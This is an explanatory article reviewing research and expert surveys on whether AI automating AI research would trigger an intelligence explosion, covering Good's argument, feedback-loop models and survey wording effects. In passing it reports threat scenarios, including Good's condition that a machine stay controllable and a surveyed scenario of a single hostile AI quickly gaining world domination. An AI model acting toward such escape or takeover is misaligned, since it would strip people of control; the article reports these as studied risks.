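# What AI researchers expect once AI automates AI research

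## The feedback loop and the questions researchers are asked

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing training methods, writing and debugging code, and deciding which experiments to run. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of it. AI systems now do a large part, mainly inside the frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general models. If AI systems come to do most or all of this work, they will in effect be building their own successors. Some researchers expect each generation of AI would then speed up work on the next, so that years of progress would happen within months. Others expect a modest speed-up, or a large one that soon ends.

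### Good's argument

The idea long predates any system that could test it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

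Good called this machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge includes it in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

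Nobody did, but the missed date does little harm to the argument, which is weak for a different reason: it gives no rates. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), notes that Good's idea was more about how an explosion begins than how far it goes or how fast its later phases run. Even the beginning is open to doubt. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's word "unquestionably" because the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if the process depends on something machines cannot supply. Suppose each new machine is 10% better at designing machines, but each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last. Each round then takes nearly twice as long as the one before, even though machines do all the designing.

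### The loop in two steps

The present-day argument requires only AI systems that can do the job of an AI researcher, whereas Good's required a machine that could outperform everyone at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) breaks the present-day argument into two steps. First, AI systems that get better and faster at AI R&D enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

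Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers this AI workforce would amount to. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a working day for a person. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier companies employ now.

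This estimate assumes that AI systems have reached the level of human experts at AI R&D, that they cost no more to run than today's systems, and that the company uses all of that capacity for research. Many of the twenty million researchers would also repeat the same work, and some problems have to be solved in order.

Chip design has had this kind of feedback for decades without an explosion. Better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because of how much of the work AI takes over. When humans do most of a job, a better tool speeds up only the rest. As AI systems take on more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

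They also list four frictions that work against this: new advances get harder to find, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time. In the economic models, a single number called the returns to research effort determines whether a growing workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is now running and getting stronger, but is still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue with no growth in human labour or computing power.

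### Software loops and hardware loops

An AI system can help develop its successor by improving software or hardware. Software here covers algorithms, data, code and how a company organises its research. Improving hardware means better chips and more of them.

Software improvements could speed up AI research sooner than hardware improvements because they don't require building anything. If an AI system found a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the company could run twice as many automated researchers on the chips it already owns, perhaps within days. A better chip design has to be manufactured first, and a larger supply of chips needs new factories, data centres and electricity. Both take years. This is why researchers are particularly interested in a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which all the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code while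 the stock of chips stays about the same.

The software loop also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. The fixed stock of chips is another constraint, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the software loop could stall for lack of computing power.

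Hardware improvements would slowly ease that shortage, and so would more money. Cunningham and colleagues include a wider economic loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computing power. A researcher who doubts that software alone can produce an explosion may still expect one through these slower routes.

### Three questions in one

Forecasts about the loop cover at least three questions that people often confuse: when AI systems will do the work of AI researchers, how much faster progress will be at that point, and how long the acceleration will last.

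Two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, both expect AI systems to take over AI research in January 2029 and progress to become five times as fast from that day. Ana thinks the easy discoveries will run out after six months and progress will then return to its old pace. Ben thinks the fast period will last five years. Ana therefore expects two and a half years' worth of progress from the fast period and, after four and a half more years at the old pace, a total of seven years' worth by January 2034. Ben expects 25 years' worth by then. Ana and Ben would give identical answers to a survey that covered only the date, or only the date and the initial speed-up.

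Forecasts often predict when AI will automate AI research, but not how fast progress will be afterward. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A reader could accept that figure and still expect the successor to be only slightly better than its predecessor, and the model after that to arrive late.

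Experts get tangled in this as well. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists for a workshop on the subject. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. They sketch four:

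- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle:** AI again does a growing share, but the extra research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law:** this is a rule from computer science under which the parts of a process that stay slow limit the whole. If AI did 80% of the work in no time and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, research would go five times faster and no more.
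- **Expanding pie:** each time AI takes over some tasks, further progress turns out to need new human contributions. Progress may be very rapid, yet people stay central to it.

The explosion and fizzle scenarios can have the same date for automation but differ in how long the acceleration lasts. In the Amdahl's law scenario, research is never fully automated. In the expanding pie scenario, research gets much faster while people keep working, so a large speedup doesn't require full automation.

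Answers about dates depend on what counts as automation. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked interviewees about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. They took the term from earlier work with a far stricter test, which required AI to be able to replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. AI systems have already passed the looser test. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between AI being able to do the research at the same cost as people and companies actually handing it over. Regulation or slow adoption could delay that handover for some time.

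"Intelligence explosion" also has several definitions, and a researcher could answer "yes" to a question about it under one and "no" under another. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and Ana's six-month burst arguably qualifies. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which can happen in equations but not in a physical system. Field and colleagues told interviewees that it meant each generation of AI building the next "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. Strictly, that definition is inconsistent, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and an acceleration has a rising one. AI safety researchers have long preferred to argue about "takeoff speed", or how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it,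 and some of them, such as Paul Christiano, measure that by the growth of the world economy.

### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

The most common name for the loop, "recursive self-improvement", is also the most confusing. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularising the term in the 2000s as an extension of Good's argument, and they complain that people now use it inconsistently. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology.

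*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, defines recursive self-improvement broadly as AI helping with its own research and development, with the improved systems then helping further. "Self" means only that the process acts on itself. By this definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way at every frontier company. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a much narrower definition, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and write that "we are not there yet".

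In the technical literature, the term often means something more modest still. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. For example, a model might draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, or train on its own solutions to mathematics problems after a checker has removed the wrong ones. Few papers study the open-ended kind, in which a system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Only 139 concern AI systems that do research. The sample favours recent work, and one person checked the sorting. It can also include only what companies choose to publish, so it may well miss the most advanced practice.

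A separate audit, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), coded the full texts of 114 studies to see what they demonstrate. Ninety of them describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, but only 26 of those 90 claim that the procedure for making improvements had itself become better, which is the part that matters for Good's argument. Four studies ran a clean test of that claim, giving the earlier and later procedures the same starting system and the same budget to see which produced the better successor.

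Poll answers are harder to interpret when respondents understand the same term differently. A machine-learning researcher who hears "recursive self-improvement" may think of a model revising its own draft, while a safety researcher thinks of I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design increasingly capable machines.

### Who the researchers are

The largest group in the surveys is machine-learning researchers in general, which in practice means people who have published at a leading conference or in a leading journal. Most of them don't work on the future of AI research. AI safety researchers work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Staff at frontier companies see models and internal measurements that outsiders don't, but their employers have a stake in the answer. Academics have less access to this information and less of a stake. Some studies also include superforecasters,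 who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments but usually aren't AI specialists.

Familiarity with the idea varies as much as opinion about it. Toner and colleagues found that the idea that automating AI R&D could be hugely consequential is widespread among frontier developers but almost unheard of in many other circles. Some survey respondents are therefore reporting a view they have argued over for years, while others may be forming one as they read the question.

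The groups also overlap heavily. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher, is a professor in Montreal and the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. His co-authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and staff of several organisations that study AI governance. The economist Anton Korinek, also a co-author, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as employers.

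Any comparison between groups therefore depends on how the groups were defined. Field and colleagues sorted their 25 interviewees by employer: seven at frontier companies, four who had left one, nine in academia, three elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. They recruited some through contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, but they had no separate category for safety researchers, so the results count anyone who does safety work at a frontier company as company staff.

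## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning conference authors

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked machine-learning researchers about an intelligence explosion. It kept the wording nearly the same, so the answers show how opinion changed over those seven years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys together. The final version came out in October 2025, but the last answers came in on 24 October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released a first version in January 2024.

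### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team contacted about 4,271 people, drawn from a random half of the authors, and that 738 (17%) replied. In 2023, AI Impacts added four more venues and wrote to every author whose address it could find. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

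The 15% response rate could have biased the results considerably, since people who already think a lot about superintelligent machines may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. But the team described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and paid respondents. In a pilot, recipients offered $50 replied at a much higher rate than those who weren't, so the team extended the offer to everyone. However, the invitations included the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so recipients could have guessed the subject.

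Grace and colleagues later used public information to compare 369 randomly chosen respondents with 589 people who hadn't responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The shortage of people from Asia may have made the forecasts slightly later, because respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Most other traits had no clear link with the answers.

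Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. This suggests the sample was not full of enthusiasts, but it also means most forecasts came from people who had not spent much time on the subject.

The shortage of people from industry matters more for this subject than for most, because AI systems do the most AI research at the frontier companies. Grace and colleagues compare the views of researchers in industry and academia on the long-run effects of advanced AI and find little difference. They don't separate out AI safety researchers or staff of frontier companies.

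Some critics distrust the surveys for other reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions about human extinction and to the group's links with effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund AI safety work, funded the surveys. The comparison with non-respondents reasonably addresses suspicions about who took part, but it doesn't address the complaint about framing, and the surveys themselves contain good evidence that framing matters.

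To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of questions, with at most one of the three about an intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey, 299, 298 and 282 people answered the three questions, a total of 879, or less than a third of the 2,778 participants. The even odds reported for an intelligence explosion therefore come from about 300 people, about a ninth of the sample.

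### The argument for tenfold faster progress

One of the three questions asked how likely an argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

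The median answer was "about even chance" in all three surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full spread of that year's 299 answers, and the organisation's page on the 2022 survey gives the earlier ones:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
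| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

(A chart in the final paper has the percentage ranges in reverse order, with "quite likely" next to 0–20%. The order in the table is the right one.)

In 2023 the answers were spread almost evenly over the lower four options, and only "quite likely" was rare, so "even chance" summarizes them poorly. The median was only narrowly in the middle option, because 47% of respondents chose one of the two below it. With 299 respondents, chance alone can shift a percentage like that by nearly six points either way, so a different random sample from the same population of researchers could easily have produced a median of "unlikely".

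The results also changed little between surveys. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the average probability was about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. Over the same period, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 14 years closer, with nearly all of that shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers in 2023 expected such AI sooner, but their view of how it would affect the pace of progress apparently hadn't changed.

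The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, since a person might agree that the loop could make progress ten times faster while doubting that it will. The phrase "technological progress" makes it harder to accept, because it covers much more than AI. Someone who expects AI research to go ten times faster, but expects drug trials and building power stations to take about as long as they do now, should reject the argument as stated. Debates about a software-driven intelligence explosion are mostly about the speed of AI progress alone, and none of the three questions measures that separately.

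### What follows human-level AI

The other two questions start from "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked respondents to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone was using them to do it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

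One group of respondents estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make technology improve dramatically faster worldwide (for example, ten times faster). The median was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. Another group estimated the chance that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The 2016 medians were the same except for the last, which was 50%.

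Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall, but gave the possibility substantial credence. That is a reasonable reading of the two-year answers. It fits the thirty-year answers less well, because an 80% chance of technology advancing ten times as fast as it does now is a radical forecast. A respondent who gave that answer thinks the change is likely but doubts it will be sudden.

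Some of those people may not believe in the feedback loop, though. Technological progress might become ten times faster because millions of AI systems join the scientific workforce, with no further acceleration after that. AI Impacts also didn't ask how long the faster pace would last, so someone with Ana's forecast and someone with Ben's would have given the same answers.

The phrase "vastly better" is also broader than it looks, because AI Impacts explained it as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Machines no more capable than HLMI would qualify if they were far cheaper to run. Given that definition, a median estimate of 10% within two years is surprisingly low.

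### Whether the answers fit together

Each respondent answered only one of these questions, so the surveys can't show whether any individual would have answered them consistently. But the questions were assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average, and their medians can fairly be compared.

The estimated chance of a dramatic speed-up is 20% after two years and 80% after thirty, which provides a check on the five-year argument. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it is 26% after five years. If it instead rises by the same amount each time the wait doubles, more of the increase comes early, and it is about 40% after five years. The median for the five-year argument is roughly 43%, near the bottom of the 41–60% range. That is higher than both interpolated figures, but the word "could" might account for the difference.

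The two periods also start at different points. The five-year argument assumes that AI systems are already doing nearly all research and development, while HLMI requires only that machines could do it. If companies and universities took three years to hand the work over, someone who firmly believes in the loop could still give a low probability for the first two years after HLMI. So could someone who expects most of the acceleration to come before HLMI, as AI speeds up the research leading to it.

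The two thirty-year medians are harder to reconcile. The median answer in one group was an 80% chance that technological progress would become about ten times as fast, while the median in the other was only a 60% chance that AI would become vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than people. Both can be right if the speed-up comes late in the thirty years, or if large numbers of roughly human-level systems are enough to cause it. But ten years at the faster rate would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and it is hard to picture that much progress leaving AI neither much better nor much cheaper.

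AI Impacts also asked what had driven past AI progress, which bears on how much adding many automated researchers would help. Answers to the 2022 survey suggest that falling hardware prices had mattered considerably more than researcher effort over the previous decade. The median respondent estimated that halving researcher effort would have reduced progress by 25%. The median estimate was a 60% reduction if the price of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

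An explosion driven by AI labour is still possible on these numbers. If halving the number of researchers leaves three-quarters of the progress, doubling it should speed progress up by a third. Eight doublings, or 256 times as many researchers, would make progress about ten times as fast. The 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate for a single company would be a much larger increase.

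This extrapolates a long way from one survey answer. A relationship that holds between half the researchers and all of them may break down long before the number of researchers grows 256-fold, especially if the supply of computing power stays the same. Grace and colleagues also suspect many people misread these questions, because so many answered 0% or 100%. Still, a researcher could think computing power has mattered most so far and also find the tenfold argument plausible.

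### How far wording moves the dates

AI Impacts directly tested how wording affects answers to questions about dates. Some participants forecast when HLMI would arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast the date of "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same.

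| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the forecasts for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart, and the gap was even larger in the two earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation had first considered several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking hard about such a job might make full automation seem further off.

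The way AI Impacts combined the answers probably adds to the gap. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. Because the method averages probabilities, a minority who put a milestone centuries away, or answered "never", can delay that crossing by decades. The typical respondent's 50% year could be much earlier.

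A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the participants gave the number of years until they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Although these are two ways of describing the same belief, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057.

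That difference is bigger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which got far more attention. The shift is probably still real. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37. The people who named years in 2023 also gave significantly earlier dates than those who answered in the same format in 2022. Comparisons between years are fairly reliable when the wording stays the same, but the dates themselves are much less reliable.

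A third method gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and how long that had taken. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. Most respondents said progress in their area had sped up, which a straight line ignores, so 19 years is if anything too long. But reaching human-level performance in one area is much easier than reaching it in everything.

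AI Impacts didn't try alternative wordings for the intelligence explosion questions, so nobody knows how much the median answers depend on phrasing. If a change of format can double the expected wait for HLMI, the difference between a 20% and a 30% chance of a sudden speed-up may not mean much.

### When AI could do an AI researcher's job

The participants who forecast full automation of labour also forecast when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They put AI researcher last. Grace and colleagues show the forecast for AI researchers in a chart without stating the year, but the average probability reaches 50% after the date for surgeons and before 2116, the date for full automation.

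The forecast year also falls after 2047, the date for HLMI, which is inconsistent if HLMI means that machines can do every task. The inconsistency comes from the same wording effect, since different people gave the two forecasts. The order of the four jobs is more reliable than the year because the same people forecast all four in the same format.

Forecasts for AI researchers also changed more than those for the other three jobs. Among respondents who named years, the date at which they gave even odds was about 22 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, with a margin of error from 9 to 35 years. The date for surgeons moved six years earlier and the date for retail salespeople three or four, while the date for truck drivers did not change. Of the four dates, only the one for AI researchers was earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey.

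Respondents seem to have found this question awkward. In the version that asked them to answer in years, it was the most skipped question in the survey, although 90% of those who saw it answered. When participants named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, the most common category was "computer and mathematical" work, which includes their own profession, ahead of the sciences and healthcare. They may know better than outsiders how hard the job is, or, like most people, they may think their own work is unusually hard to replace.

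The forecasts for individual research tasks were earlier. Participants thought it at least 50% likely that by 2028 AI would be able to download an open language model and improve it by further training, with no human help after a one-sentence instruction. They were less confident about larger pieces of research. They gave only six of the survey's 39 tasks less than an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These included both replicating a published machine-learning study and carrying out a new one, written up well enough for a leading conference.

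People who forecast a fast intelligence explosion usually assume the opposite order, with AI research among the first jobs that machines take over and most other work following soon after. If AI research is one of the last, machines will already do nearly everything else by the time they automate it, and the resulting feedback loop will have less left to transform. A respondent could therefore accept every step of the tenfold argument and still think it has little to do with the next few decades.

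### What has changed since 2023

Three years later, the forecast order looks doubtful. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea of AI building better AI was abstract and futuristic until recently. Conitzer argues that it is now plausible because frontier systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and sustain work over long periods, and that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

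The 2023 respondents expected two of those abilities to come late. Besides the machine-learning studies, the six slow tasks included proving new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and solving a long-standing open mathematical problem. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories have inside knowledge, but they also have interests at stake, and believing that automation may be close doesn't prove that it is. But Anthropic found that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, which would be very odd if AI researcher were one of the last jobs to be automated.

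The answers about what happens after HLMI may have held up better than the predicted dates for its arrival. They assume HLMI exists, so they don't depend on when it arrives, and they barely changed between 2016 and 2023, while the predicted dates changed a lot. But almost everyone who gave them was imagining a distant situation. Researchers who now watch AI systems run experiments might answer the same questions quite differently.

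### Newer surveys of the wider field

More recent surveys of AI researchers cover large samples but mostly ask about other things. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), report on what they believe is the largest such survey so far. Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, reports that the team surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, before there were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks.

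The UCL team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and got 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted the answers by hand and found that only 3% of researchers named a threat to human existence. The most common worry was malicious use (11%), followed by other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Karanam sees this as a correction to headlines about extinction.

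This result is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that 38% of its 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening. The percentages also depend on how finely Karanam divided the answers. The separate categories of existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and advanced AI (2.0%) together make up as much as 9% of the answers, about the same as misinformation.

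Researchers seldom raised anything like AI automating AI research. About 1.6% worried most about the speed of development, and 1.0% worried that progress would stall. Karanam's table has no category for AI that improves itself. Most researchers apparently weren't thinking about self-improvement in the summer of 2024, which agrees with what Toner and colleagues found outside the frontier companies. The researchers surveyed might still have accepted the argument if someone had presented it to them.

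The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, came closer to the subject in its 2025 survey. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

That figure gives sceptics of an intelligence explosion some support, though less than it first seems. Scaling up means making the same kind of system larger, with more data and computing power, whereas the feedback loop is supposed to work by finding new methods. A researcher could believe that today's methods will never be enough and that AI systems will help discover methods that are. Doubts about scaling are a better reason to expect the acceleration to start later than to expect it to be slower.

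In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 people what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the more than half who favored slowing or halting frontier development three years later, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress worldwide and gave no option to stop. A preference for slower progress also isn't a forecast, since a researcher might hold it out of fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than anyone can follow, or because of harms that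 today's systems already cause.

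## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Surveys of the AI safety field mostly cover the date of human-level AI, the chance of catastrophe, and which work deserves more money. They rarely cover how fast AI will improve once it does AI research itself. AI Impacts asked conference authors about an intelligence explosion, but nobody seems to have asked a sample of safety researchers the same questions. This omission is strange because safety researchers have argued about takeoff speed since at least 2008.

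### The few questions about speed

The omission dates back to at least 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of 35 people at a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive (the median for even odds was 2050), who would build it, and how good or bad the results would be, but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

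One open question incidentally produced a forecast of what would follow automated AI research. Participants could name a milestone that would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Most answers involved milestones such as emulated monkey brains or a machine with a toddler's abilities, but one participant wrote "An AI that is a human level AI researcher". That participant therefore expected AI to go from automating AI research to human-level ability in everything in less than five years.

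In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom polled several groups, including attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. They asked how likely machines were to far surpass human level within two years of reaching it. The typical answer was about 10%, the same as AI Impacts later got from researchers who had published at AI conferences. But the respondents were philosophers and AI specialists, and few of them would have described their job as AI safety.

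*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* contains the closest thing to a takeoff question for the safety field. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated how likely various scenarios were, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. In one scenario, a single hostile AI system "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". The median probability for this scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

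The 10% figure is for a scenario that combines a fast takeoff, a single dominant system, hostile goals and a catastrophe, not for fast takeoff alone. A researcher who is certain that takeoff will be fast could still give this scenario 2% if they expect several AI systems to advance quickly together. A fast takeoff that ends well doesn't count. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for this scenario since joining the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett warn against taking that as doubt about fast takeoff, since respondents may have come to think that some other disaster would happen first. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random.

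Some informal online polls of people interested in effective altruism asked for separate dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and for a "singularity". The median dates were 2035 for AGI and about 2038 for the singularity on one forum, and 2030 and 2040 on another. Subtracting one median from the other is a risky way to forecast takeoff, because the result can differ from the gap that individual voters expect. In the same polls, the median date for severe social disruption was about one year after the median date for AGI, but matching each voter's own two answers gave a gap of about three years.

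Other studies of the field focused on different topics. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop collected demographics, personality traits and opinions on alignment topics from about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 safety experts about the field's overall strategy and deliberately avoided the details of particular arguments.

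### The summit survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 meeting, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not any employer has switched. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Among the 48 people who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

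Several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical work. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, and expected robots to be the bottleneck for the rest.

The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. People disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and one put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.

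Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk. In a sample of 59, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in twenty. Many attendees evidently expect AGI soon but think humanity will probably cope, while others expect it later and are more pessimistic.

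None of the published questions were about the speed of progress after AGI, but attendees brought it up themselves. One respondent said that many arguments for slower timelines are really about takeoff, because they depend on how long AI takes to spread through the economy. In memos for the meeting, attendees disagreed about whether handing safety research over to AI systems is a real plan or just a hope.

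### Who gets asked

When the results came out, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the views of one social circle, pointed them to memos by that circle's most prominent members, and presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

An organiser accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought the memos mattered less than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. Another commenter said this missed the point, because other groups that worry about extinction, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, think quite differently. An attendee thought about half of the five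 groups this commenter listed were decently represented.

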